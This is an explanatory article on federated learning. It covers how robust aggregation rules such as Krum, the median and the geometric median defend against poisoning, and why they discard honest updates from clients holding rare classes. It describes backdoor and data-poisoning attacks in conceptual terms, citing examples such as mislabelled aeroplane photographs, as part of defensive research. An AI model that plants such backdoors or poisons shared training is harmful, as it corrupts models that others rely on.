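# Why robust aggregation in federated learning rejects honest rare-class updates, and what this costs in defence against poisoning

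## Federated learning, poisoning attacks and robust aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without any of them handing over their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central server, which merges them with the other parties' changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method and proposed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with examples including next-word prediction and photo ranking. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists finance, health and entertainment among its later uses.

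Keeping the data with each party helps privacy, but it also means that the server can't check the data behind each update. An attacker who controls a few of the parties can send updates that damage the model. The usual defence compares the updates with one another and discards or shrinks those that lie far from the rest. Honest parties with unusual data, such as a hospital that treats a disease few others see, tend to send unusual updates too, so the defence discards or shrinks some of theirs as well. Researchers disagree about how much of this error can be corrected without letting attackers' updates through.

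### One round of federated averaging

The participants are clients, each a device or organisation that trains on its own data. McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model $w_t$, which is a long vector of parameters. It picks a random set of clients and sends them $w_t$. Each client $k$ splits its data into small batches and, for every batch $b$, takes a step

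$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's predictions are and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data the client holds a model of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns it. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

$N_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$, and $N$ is the total over the clients in the round. Because the weights sum to one, the same rule also reads

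$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\, u_k, \qquad u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t .$$

The vector $u_k$ is the client's update, and it is the object that every defence discussed below works on.

The average is a natural target because, if each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, the weighted average of the updates equals the step the server would have taken with all those clients' data in one place. In that case $u_k$ is the client's gradient times $-\eta$, which is also why papers in the field often write "gradient" where others write "update". With many local steps, the equality becomes an approximation. McMahan and colleagues accepted the approximation because taking many local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. Plain averaging weights a client with unusual data only by its number of examples.

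The training examples never leave the client, so the server receives only updates. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, say the server can inspect and manipulate the shared model and inspect single updates, but has no access to training or test data. Updates can still reveal private information. Zhang and colleagues point to attacks that recover it, and McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple model that takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the combined update. This prevents the server from extracting private information from a single client's update, but it also hides the individual updates that most defences against poisoning need to inspect.

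In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) suggest that a realistic phone deployment has ten million clients or more, of which the server selects perhaps 100 to 1,000 per round. At that scale, the server may receive updates from a given phone only occasionally, so it has little history by which to judge that phone.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Plain averaging offers no protection against poisoning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single client can make the result equal any vector it likes. This is possible because a client can send any update, and the sum doesn't limit that update's effect. For example, if nine clients send the number 1 and a tenth sends −1,000, the average is −99.1.

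Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through bad training data or manipulated updates, and an attacker is a client that sends harmful updates. Researchers call an attacker "Byzantine" if it can send anything, may know what the other clients sent, and may coordinate with other attackers. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so a defence that works under them should also work against less capable attackers and faulty hardware.

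Attacks differ in their aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or prevents training from converging. A backdoor makes the model err on inputs the attacker chooses while it works normally on everything else. Sun and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels certain green cars as birds but classifies all other cars correctly. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, reserve "Byzantine attack" for the untargeted kind, but in its older sense "Byzantine" refers to what a faulty machine can send, regardless of aim.

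A backdoor is harder to notice than an untargeted attack, which lowers overall accuracy. The backdoor barely changes that figure, and the defender usually does not know which inputs to check. Overall accuracy can also hide damage that no attacker caused. A model can forget a class that makes up one percent of the test set and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

Backdoors also give the defender a reason to keep unusual clients. Earlier work on backdoors assumed that honest clients hold no examples of the kind under attack. Sun and colleagues instead let honest clients hold correctly labelled ones, and observe that these clients can then correct the attacked model. An honest client with green cars is therefore part of the defence, and a filter that removes it helps the attacker.

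### The main aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule combines client updates in a way that limits the influence of a minority of them, even if that minority is arbitrary. If $f$ of the $n$ clients in a round are attackers, every such rule needs $f < n/2$, since a majority of attackers could pose as the honest clients. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) gives the usual statement of this limit, that the problem has no solution beyond it.

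The server does not know $f$, but several rules need a number, so whoever runs the server must choose $\hat f$, the number of attackers that the rule is set to withstand. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) describes $\hat f$ as a hyperparameter, a setting that a person fixes rather than one found by training. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, explicitly separate $f$ from $\hat f$. Many papers do not, though the distinction matters a good deal for rare classes. The examples that follow use $n = 20$ and $\hat f = 5$.

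Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one update and throws away the others. It scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n - \hat f - 2$ other updates closest to $u_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the aggregate. With 20 clients and $\hat f = 5$, each score counts 13 neighbours and ignores the 6 farthest updates. The ignoring is essential. A score that counted everyone would let two colluding attackers get an update of their choice selected, because very remote updates would distort all the totals. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires $2\hat f + 2 < n$.

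Later papers often use a slightly different neighbourhood, so their formulas can differ by one neighbour. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) ignores only the $\hat f$ farthest updates instead of $\hat f + 1$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) explains that this change raises the tolerance to any $\hat f < n/2$.

Multi-Krum keeps more than one update. It computes the same scores and averages the $m$ updates that score lowest:

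$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in S_m} u_i ,$$

where $S_m$ is the set of those $m$ clients. Krum is the case $m = 1$. A common choice is $m = n - \hat f$, which in the running example keeps 15 updates and discards 5. Blanchard and colleagues had proposed a slower version that picks one update, removes it and scores the rest afresh. They mentioned the one-pass version as an alternative and left its robustness as an open problem. Practitioners adopted it anyway, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, cite a long list of papers that prefer it to Krum. They also supply what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, though the 2022 paper on momentums had already proved a guarantee of a related kind for a close variant.

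Krum and Multi-Krum treat an update as a unit. Two other rules, both of which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse, go through the parameters one at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes, for each coordinate $c$, the ordinary median of the values that the clients sent:

$$[\mathrm{med}]_c = \mathrm{median}\big([u_1]_c, \ldots, [u_n]_c\big).$$

The median uses only the middle value (or the middle two). Every other value matters only by being above or below it, so a client that submits a large change to a parameter has no more effect than one that submits a change slightly larger than the median.

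The trimmed mean is less drastic. In each coordinate it deletes the $\hat f$ largest and the $\hat f$ smallest values and averages what remains:

$$[\mathrm{TM}]_c = \frac{1}{n - 2\hat f} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c} x ,$$

where $\mathcal{X}_c$ is the set of surviving values. With 20 clients and $\hat f = 5$ it averages the middle 10. (Yin and colleagues write the trimmed fraction as $\beta$; it corresponds to $\hat f / n$.) Neither the median nor the trimmed mean throws out a client wholesale. A client loses its say in those parameters where its value is extreme and keeps it in the others. That sounds mild, but the parameters where a client is extreme may be the very ones on which it has something to teach.

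The geometric median returns to whole updates but discards none of them. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - u_i \rVert .$$

The distances are not squared, and everything depends on that. With squared distances the minimiser is the plain average, and an update pulls on the result in proportion to how far away it lies. Without the square, each update pulls with the same force whatever its distance. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, compute the point by repeated averaging, and the weights in their algorithm make the shrinkage visible. At each step an update has weight

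$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{\max(\nu, \lVert v - u_i \rVert)} ,$$

times a factor for the client's number of examples, with $\nu$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An update ten times as far from the current estimate $v$ therefore has a tenth of the weight. It still counts, but a small group of distant clients can hardly move the result.

Pillutla and colleagues chose this method because each step is an ordinary weighted average, which secure aggregation can compute without showing the server any individual update. Three steps per round were enough in their experiments. The method assumes that even a client with a corrupted update follows the aggregation protocol faithfully. As Chen and colleagues note, neither the geometric median nor the coordinate-wise median takes $\hat f$ as an input. Both tolerate a fixed share of corrupted updates, just under half.

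Norm clipping looks only at how long an update is. The server sets a limit $M$ and replaces each update with

$$\frac{u_k}{\max(1, \lVert u_k \rVert / M)} ,$$

which leaves short updates alone and scales long ones down to length $M$ without changing their direction. A harsher variant, norm thresholding, ignores every update longer than $M$. Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients per round. In most rounds 90 percent of honest updates had a length below 2, and a limit of 3 held off the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task. Clipping has no $\hat f$, but somebody still has to pick $M$, and Sun and colleagues say plainly that they have no recipe for it.

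### The assumption of a single centre

These rules largely share the assumption that honest updates form one cluster around the update the server wants, so they treat anything far outside that cluster as suspect. Norm clipping needs only a weak form of this assumption, that honest updates lie within $M$ of the zero vector. The other rules need honest updates to lie close to one another.

The picture was accurate for the setting in which the theory began. Blanchard and colleagues assume that every honest worker draws its examples uniformly and independently from the same source. Each honest gradient is then a noisy estimate of the same vector, the true gradient, and honest workers differ only because of random sampling. Yin and colleagues also assume that every machine samples from one distribution, as do Pillutla and colleagues in their convergence proof. A company that splits its dataset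 at random across its machines satisfies this assumption.

Even then, the guarantee holds only if the honest gradients are tightly clustered. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues require that the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, multiplied by a factor that depends on $n$ and $\hat f$, be less than the length of the true gradient. The factor is about 11.6 for 20 workers and $\hat f = 5$, so the typical distance must be less than 9 percent of the true gradient's length. If it is larger, each worker can compute its gradient on a larger batch, which reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

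That remedy works only if the clients' data come from a common source. If clients hold different kinds of data, a larger batch brings each client's update closer to that client's own mean but no closer to the other clients' means. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give a toy example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Half the clients hold the number −1 and half hold +1, give or take one client. The server wants the mean, which is close to 0, but no client holds a value near 0. Krum, the median and the geometric median all return −1 or +1, even though no client is attacking.

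Federated learning makes this situation normal. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues named it as a defining property of the setting, since the data on a person's phone reflect that person's habits and do not represent the population. The paper that introduced Krum, by Blanchard and colleagues, instead treats a worker with lopsided data as faulty. It lists "biases in the way the data samples are distributed among the processes" among the practical causes of Byzantine failure, alongside stalled processes. That is reasonable in a data centre, where such biases mean that someone distributed the data badly. But a hospital with unusual patients is not faulty, and much of the later dispute comes from applying aggregation rules such as Krum outside the setting that justified them.

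Researchers have known for years that robust aggregation depends on honest updates being similar. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that most guarantees assume honest updates "cluster tightly around a shared mean", which rarely holds in practice. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) still lists the concentration of honest updates among the conditions robust rules depend on. Newer theory allows clients' data to differ, but it requires some bound on how far honest clients differ, because no rule can guarantee anything without one.

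### Label skew, rare classes and false rejection

Clients can differ in many ways. The one that matters most for rare classes is label skew: clients hold different proportions of the classes, while examples of any one class look alike wherever they are. Huang and colleagues write it as

$$P_i(y) \neq P_j(y), \qquad P_i(x \mid y) = P_j(x \mid y),$$

where $y$ is the class, $x$ the input, and $i$ and $j$ are two clients. Their example is a set of hospitals with different specialities. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in each of them, but one sees it daily and another hardly ever.

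Experiments usually create label skew artificially. The researcher takes a standard image dataset and divides each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls the unevenness. A large $\alpha$ gives every client a similar mix of classes. When $\alpha$ is far below 1, many clients have only some of the classes. Common values include 0.5 and 0.1, with 0.1 producing much more severe skew.

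A class is rare if few clients hold it or if it has few examples overall. A disease with thousands of recorded cases is rare in the first sense if a single hospital has them all, and a defence that judges clients one by one can then lose every case by rejecting that hospital. Rarity also occurs within a class. In Sun and colleagues' digit data, different writers' sevens look different, so an unusual way of writing a seven may be rare even though sevens are not.

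False rejection means discarding an honest client's update as malicious, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest updates discarded this way. The term fits Multi-Krum and norm thresholding best. Krum always discards all but one update, so it is more useful to ask which clients it ever selects. The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median reject individual values rather than clients, while the geometric median and norm clipping reject nothing. Under these last four rules, a client can still lose most of its influence, which for a rare class may have the same effect as rejection.

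Multi-Krum rejects a fixed number of updates whether or not there are attackers. With 20 clients, $\hat f = 5$ and $m = 15$, it discards five updates in every round. If there are no attackers, all five are honest, and the false-positive rate is 25 percent. This hardly matters when clients have identical data, because the rejections are random and the other fifteen updates carry the same information. Under label skew, the rejections are no longer random. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) warns that the classical rules may exclude "informative minority clients". If the same few clients are excluded round after round, the model never learns the information that only their data contains.

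## How an honest rare-class update comes to look like an attack

Under label skew, the mix of classes on a client largely determines where its update lies. Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, derive this in two lines. Let $\pi_{iz}$ be the share of class $z$ in client $i$'s data, and let $Q_z$ be the distribution of examples of class $z$, which label skew takes to be the same on every client. With $c$ classes, and writing $\xi$ for a labelled example, client $i$'s data distribution and expected gradient are

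$$P_i(\xi) = \sum_{z=1}^{c} \pi_{iz}\, Q_z(\xi),$$

$$\mathbb{E}\, g_i = \sum_{\xi} P_i(\xi)\, \nabla \ell(w;\xi) = \sum_{z=1}^{c} \pi_{iz}\, \gamma_z , \qquad \gamma_z = \sum_{\xi} Q_z(\xi)\, \nabla \ell(w;\xi).$$

The vector $\gamma_z$ is the average gradient on examples of class $z$. All clients start the round from the same model, so they share the same $c$ vectors and differ only in the weights they put on them. If each client takes one gradient step, their updates also differ only in these weights.

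The set of all weighted averages of $c$ points is a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A client with a single class is at a corner, while one whose mix matches the whole population is at the mean, which the server is meant to estimate. Bao and He tested this on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset. Its ten classes give a nine-dimensional simplex, and the variance of the honest gradients did concentrate in the first nine principal components.

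With real, finite datasets, this holds only approximately. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) notes that a client's gradient is exactly a weighted average of its own class gradients, but that these are close to the shared $\gamma_z$ only if the client has enough examples of the class. A client with only a handful of rare-class examples therefore fits the simplex worst.

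Gradients for different classes can point in very different directions. Erbani and colleagues trained a network on the three-species Iris dataset and tracked the angles between the class gradients. The angles often exceeded 90 degrees, and two of the species at times had nearly opposite gradients. A step that helps the model on one class can therefore hurt it on another. The experiment used one small, centrally trained network, though Erbani and colleagues cite similar observations elsewhere.

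The mean gradient lies close to that of the common classes because they make up most of the data. Suppose a rare class $r$ makes up a share $\rho$ of all data and has the average gradient $\gamma_r$, while the remaining classes have the average gradient $\gamma_{\text{rest}}$. The mean is $\rho\,\gamma_r + (1-\rho)\,\gamma_{\text{rest}}$. If $D$ is the distance between $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_{\text{rest}}$, a client with only the rare class lies $(1-\rho)D$ from the mean, and a client with a typical mix of the other classes lies $\rho D$ from it. For a class that makes up one percent of the data, the rare-class client is 99 times as far from the mean as the typical client.

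### Different data and sampling noise

An honest update can also lie far from the rest because the client has few examples. Bao and He separate the two effects. With $\mu$ for the average of the honest gradients,

$$\underbrace{g_i - \mathbb{E}\mu}_{\text{total deviation}} = \underbrace{(g_i - \mathbb{E} g_i)}_{\text{inner deviation}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E} g_i - \mathbb{E}\mu)}_{\text{outer deviation}} .$$

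Inner deviation is sampling noise, the gap between the examples a client used and the distribution they came from. Outer deviation is the gap between that client's distribution and the combined distribution of all clients. Outer deviation is zero when all clients draw from the same distribution, as assumed in the original theory of Krum.

A client's inner deviation tends to shrink as it gets more data. An honest client averages the gradients of its sampled examples, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) sets out that this average is an unbiased estimate of the client's full gradient. If the gradient of one example has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $N_i$ independent examples has variance $\sigma^2 / N_i$. A client with 5 examples therefore has 100 times the noise variance of a client with 500, and its typical inner deviation is 10 times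 as large. Artificial label skew can make the amount of data per client vary by nearly as much as a side effect. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients with $\alpha = 0.1$, and the smallest client got 143 images while the largest got 10,704, a factor of 75.

When a client draws a fresh batch from a large dataset every round, the noise in its updates changes direction and averages out over time. A phone with only five examples uses the same five every round, so its noise keeps pointing roughly the same way, and the server can't easily distinguish it from a real difference in data.

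Outer deviation doesn't shrink with more data. Erbani and colleagues prove that under label skew, honest gradients converge to different limits as the amount of data goes to infinity, provided the class gradients differ.

Both deviations enter the distances that Krum adds up. For two honest clients with independent samples and the same per-example variance,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N_i} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N_j} + \lVert \mathbb{E} g_i - \mathbb{E} g_j \rVert^2 .$$

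A client's score counts its own noise once for every neighbour, so a small client scores badly even if its mix of classes is ordinary. For a small clinic that mostly treats a rare disease, both the noise term and the last term worsen the score.

### Classes the model has not learned

The lengths of the class gradients change during training, and they change to the disadvantage of rare classes. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns one score per class into probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_c$ that sum to one. The standard loss for an example of class $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Its derivative with respect to the score of class $k$ is

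$$p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. For the true class the size of this error is $1 - p_y$. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02, the error is 0.98. If it gives 0.95, the error is 0.05, about a twentieth as large. Training passes this error back through every earlier layer, so, other things being equal, the whole gradient grows or shrinks with it.

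An untrained model with ten classes gives each of them a probability of about 0.1, so every class starts with an error of about 0.9. As the model learns the common classes, their errors shrink towards zero, while the error for a class it has not learned stays large.

Defences look for unusually long updates, among other signs of attack, because an attacker can scale up its update to gain influence. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies "q-fair" federated learning, in which each client multiplies its update by a power of its own loss, so that clients the model serves badly count for more. The server receives only the product, so it cannot tell from an update's length whether the client had a high loss or scaled the update deliberately. Under seven attacks, a filter that judged updates by length rejected between 22 and 36 percent of the honest updates from the fifth of clients with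 the highest losses, depending on the dataset. The fairness scaling lengthens exactly these updates, so the figures probably overstate how often the filter would reject ordinary honest updates.

The softmax also makes clients disagree about the sign of a change. *OvA-LP* (2025) describes the effect, following earlier work, as an imbalance between pulls and pushes. An example of class $r$ pulls that class's part of the final layer towards itself, and an example of any other class pushes it away. The simplest parameter to follow is the bias of class $r$, a constant that the model adds to the class's score. After one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, client $i$'s update to that bias is

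$$\eta\,(\pi_{ir} - \bar p_{ir}),$$

where $\bar p_{ir}$ is the average probability that the model gives class $r$ on the client's data. Suppose this is 0.02 everywhere. Clients without the class send $-0.02\eta$, and clients with nothing else send $+0.98\eta$. If two clients in ten have the class, the average is $+0.18\eta$ and the median is $-0.02\eta$. The coordinate-wise median therefore lowers the rare class's score in a round in which plain averaging would have raised it.

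These steps imply a loop. A rule rejects the rare-class update because it is distant, so the model doesn't learn the class, the error stays near 1, and the next update is distant again. The loop follows from the formulas and is not a measured result for Krum or any other distance-based rule. Because the error cannot exceed 1, rejection keeps the update distant but doesn't push it ever further away.

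Rahman and colleagues measured something close to this loop with a different filter. Each client reports the shared model's accuracy on its own data, and the server lowers its trust in clients that report low accuracy. An honest client's expected accuracy is $\sum_k \pi_{ik} A_k$, where $A_k$ is the model's accuracy on class $k$, so it falls below average whenever the client has more than its share of the classes the model gets wrong. In runs without any attacker, the filter excluded an average of 16.0 of the 20 honest clients at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 18.3 at $\alpha = 0.1$, with exclusions accumulating over successive rounds. But this filter bars a client permanently after enough penalties, while Krum evaluates every client afresh each round, so we can't tell from this experiment how fast such a loop would run under Krum.

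### Ten clients, worked through

The effect on the aggregation rules is easiest to see without any noise. Take ten honest clients and a model with two parameters. Eight clients with common classes send the update $(1, 0)$, and two with a rare class send $(0, 1)$. The server has set $\hat f = 2$. Plain averaging gives

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\big[\,8\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,1)\,\big] = (0.8,\ 0.2).$$

Krum scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its $n - \hat f - 2 = 6$ nearest neighbours. The squared distance between the two groups is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. A common-class client has seven others at distance zero, so its score is 0. A rare-class client has only one other at distance zero, and its other five nearest neighbours are common-class clients, so its score is $0 + 5 \times 2 = 10$. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, which is $(1, 0)$.

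Multi-Krum with $m = n - \hat f = 8$ averages the eight updates with the lowest scores, which here are the eight common-class updates, so the result is again $(1, 0)$. Other versions of the rule keep fewer updates. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) sets $m = n - \hat f - 2$, which is 6 here. *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the slower form that picks one update at a time, and the condition in its proof allows at most 3 picks with ten clients and $\hat f = 2$. Both versions select only common-class updates and return $(1, 0)$.

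The coordinate-wise median is $(1, 0)$. The first coordinate has two zeros and eight ones, so its two middle values are both 1. The second has eight zeros and two ones, so its two middle values are both 0.

The trimmed mean deletes the two largest and two smallest values in each coordinate. In the first coordinate it deletes the two zeros and two of the ones, and the remaining six values average 1. In the second it deletes the two ones and two of the zeros, and the remaining six average 0. The rule also deletes values from common-class clients, but six identical copies remain, so none of the common-class information is lost. With very few clients, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median can give the same result. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses four clients, so trimming one value at each end leaves the same two middle values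 that the median averages.

The geometric median minimises the total distance to all ten updates. Let $a$ be the distance from a candidate point $v$ to $(1,0)$ and $b$ its distance to $(0,1)$. The two updates are $\sqrt 2$ apart, so $a + b \ge \sqrt 2$, and

$$8a + 2b \;\ge\; 8a + 2(\sqrt 2 - a) \;=\; 2\sqrt 2 + 6a .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $a = 0$, where $v = (1,0)$ and the total is $2\sqrt 2 \approx 2.83$, compared with 4.53 at the plain average. Starting from the plain average, three steps of Pillutla and colleagues' algorithm reduce the rare class's share of the result from 20 percent to 5.9 percent, then 1.5 percent, then 0.4 percent.

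All five rules therefore return $(1, 0)$, and the rare class's coordinate doesn't move.

Noise changes this answer much more for the geometric median than for Krum. Suppose each update also carries independent noise of length 3, about twice the gap between the groups. In a model with very many parameters, such noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so every update lies at a similar distance from any central point and gets a similar weight. The rare class then gets about 19 percent of the weight in the geometric median, close to the 20 percent it gets under plain averaging. Krum's scores become roughly 108 for a common-class client and 118 for a rare-class one. The relative difference is small, but Krum uses only the ranking, so the rare-class clients still come last unless the noise lengths vary enough to reorder them. Bao and He found less bias with the geometric median than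 with Krum, which they attribute to the geometric median giving every update a positive weight.

The result also depends on the number of groups. In the example, one group has more than half the clients, so it determines the geometric median. If the honest updates form several groups and none has half the clients, the geometric median can land between them, at what *SpectralKrum* calls a "compromise" point that may match no client's update.

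Later in training, the same ten clients would send updates of different lengths. With the errors computed above, the eight common-class updates shrink to about $(0.05, 0)$, while the two rare-class updates stay near $(0, 0.98)$. The plain average is now $(0.04, 0.196)$. Most of what the model still has to learn is in the two rare-class clients' data, but all five rules return $(0.05, 0)$. Norm clipping treated the two groups alike when all updates had length 1, but it no longer does. A limit of $M = 0.1$ leaves the common-class updates unchanged, cuts the rare-class ones to $(0, 0.1)$ and gives $(0.04, 0.02)$, with about a tenth of the rare-class movement that plain averaging would produce.

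Suppose instead that the two clients at $(0, 1)$ are attackers who have agreed to send the same harmful update. The server receives the same ten vectors as before. Any rule that uses only these vectors must give the same answer in both cases, but the right answer is $(0.8, 0.2)$ if the two clients are honest and $(1, 0)$ if they are attackers. With $\hat f = 2$, the rules above give $(1, 0)$, which leaves out the minority's updates.

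Bao and He turn this into a necessary condition. Under label skew, the honest clients behind each class must outweigh the attackers, or the attackers can form a group that takes the place of a class. Two rare-class clients don't outweigh two possible attackers. These rules can fail even when the condition is met. With three rare-class clients and seven others, the common-class clients have six neighbours at distance zero, and Krum still returns $(1, 0)$.

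### Selection bias

Given the same ten updates each round, Krum picks a rare-class client zero times in 100 rounds, so later rounds don't make up for the error in earlier ones. Suppose the server instead picked one of the ten clients at random each round and used only that client's update. Every round would still be badly wrong, since neither $(1,0)$ nor $(0,1)$ is near the mean. But over 100 rounds the server would pick a rare-class client about 20 times, give or take 4, and the total movement would be close to that of plain averaging.

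Bao and He call this selection bias. The rule chooses some clients much more often than others, so the aggregate is wrong in the same direction every round, even without attackers. In their illustration, the honest gradients form two groups, one per class, and three standard rules all choose the larger group. A model trained this way would assign every example to that group's class. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a rule must not only select honest clients but also select each of them about equally often. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) calls the same danger "survival bias", which affects the shared model when the server removes too many updates.

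The bias persists even when different devices take part in each round. In a large phone deployment, the server draws new clients every round, and a draw may by chance include many with the rare class. If a fifth of all phones have the class and the server draws ten, Krum with $\hat f = 2$ chooses a rare-class update only when at least six of the ten have it, or with even odds when exactly five do. Krum therefore chooses a rare-class update in about 2 percent of rounds, compared with 20 percent under random choice. If one phone in a hundred has the class, Krum almost never chooses such an update.

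Attackers can make the bias worse by taking places that honest clients would have had. Rahman and colleagues ran Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 8 of which trained on deliberately wrong labels. When all clients had a similar mix of classes, the rule excluded all 8 attackers and 2 of the 12 honest clients (17 percent). Under moderate skew ($\alpha = 1$), it excluded only 6 attackers and 4 honest clients (33 percent). The rule excluded ten clients in both cases, so each attacker it let in pushed out one more honest client.

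These results don't show which honest clients were excluded. *FLARE* (2025) and *OmniMed-FL* (2026), a study of federated learning for clinical diagnosis, both suggest that clients with rare data are the ones affected, though *OmniMed-FL* did not test this. Experiments need to report accuracy for each class to show whether the loss falls on rare classes.

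## What rare classes lose in experiments

Robust aggregation can leave a model unable to recognise most classes even when no client is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 on an unbalanced version of MNIST. Each digit class was about half the size of the one before, so the largest had roughly 500 times as many images as the smallest. They sorted the images by class and cut the sorted list into equal pieces, one for each client. The paper gives the number of clients as 20 in the main text and 24 in the appendix.

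With 24 clients, about twelve would hold only the most common digit, six only the second most common and three only the third. The last three clients would hold almost all the images of the other seven digits. For comparison, Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the aggregation rules with the images shuffled across clients, so that every client had a similar mix. The test accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

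| Rule | Images shuffled across clients | Images split by class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

Centred clipping, one of the proposed repairs, limits how far any one update can pull the result away from a starting guess, and it lost nothing here. The other three robust rules did well when every client had a similar mix of digits, but lost 8 to 17 points once a few clients held all the rare digits. Krum's loss can't be due to overestimating the number of attackers, because Karimireddy and colleagues define the rule with the true number, which was zero.

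These scores understate the damage, because Karimireddy and colleagues thinned out the test set in the same proportions as the training set. The most common digit makes up half of the test images, the top two 75 percent and the top three 87.5 percent. A model that recognised those three digits perfectly and none of the others would score 87.5 percent on this test, but only 30 percent on a test with equal numbers of each digit. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models learned only the top two or three classes. Scores between 80 and 90 percent are consistent with that, but they inferred it from overall accuracy, not from a score for each digit. Krum's result also had a standard deviation of 4.75 points over three runs, so some of its models probably learned more digits than others.

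Because of the same weighting, a high score does not mean that a model learned every class. The seven most common digits make up 99.3 percent of the test set, so a model could misclassify every image of the three rarest and still beat the 98.75 percent that plain averaging achieved. MNIST has about 1,000 test images per digit, so about two images of the rarest digit remain after thinning. The experiment therefore shows that three robust rules lost several classes that averaging learned, but it does not show that averaging learned them all.

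Bao, Wu and He introduced a measure in 2022 that avoids this problem. The recall of a class is the share of its examples that the model classifies correctly. They train one model with plain averaging and another with the robust rule, both without attackers, and report the largest drop in recall over all classes:

$$\max_z \left( R_z^{\text{average}} - R_z^{\text{rule}} \right),$$

where $R_z$ is the recall of class $z$. Every class counts equally, however few examples it has. If the model forgets a tiny class entirely, this measure can rise to 100 points even though overall accuracy barely moves.

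By this measure, Krum and the coordinate-wise median did worst, and their models failed completely on some classes. Multi-Krum usually had good overall accuracy but still lost noticeable recall on individual classes. This may be more worrying in practice, because a check of overall accuracy would reveal Krum's failure but might well miss Multi-Krum's. The geometric median was less biased, but in Bao, Wu and He's runs with attackers it resisted attacks less well than Multi-Krum.

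### Airline photographs that Krum never accepted

The experiments above measure the finished model. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, also recorded which clients the server accepted. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One class is aeroplanes, but none of the pictures shows a Southwest Airlines plane. An attacker held photographs of Southwest planes labelled as trucks, to plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients other photographs of Southwest planes with the correct label. There were 200 clients, and ten took part in each round.

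Krum never selected an update from any of the ten honest clients with Southwest images. It never selected the attacker either. A server that picked one participant at random each round would choose one of the ten in about 5 percent of rounds, or about 15 times in 300.

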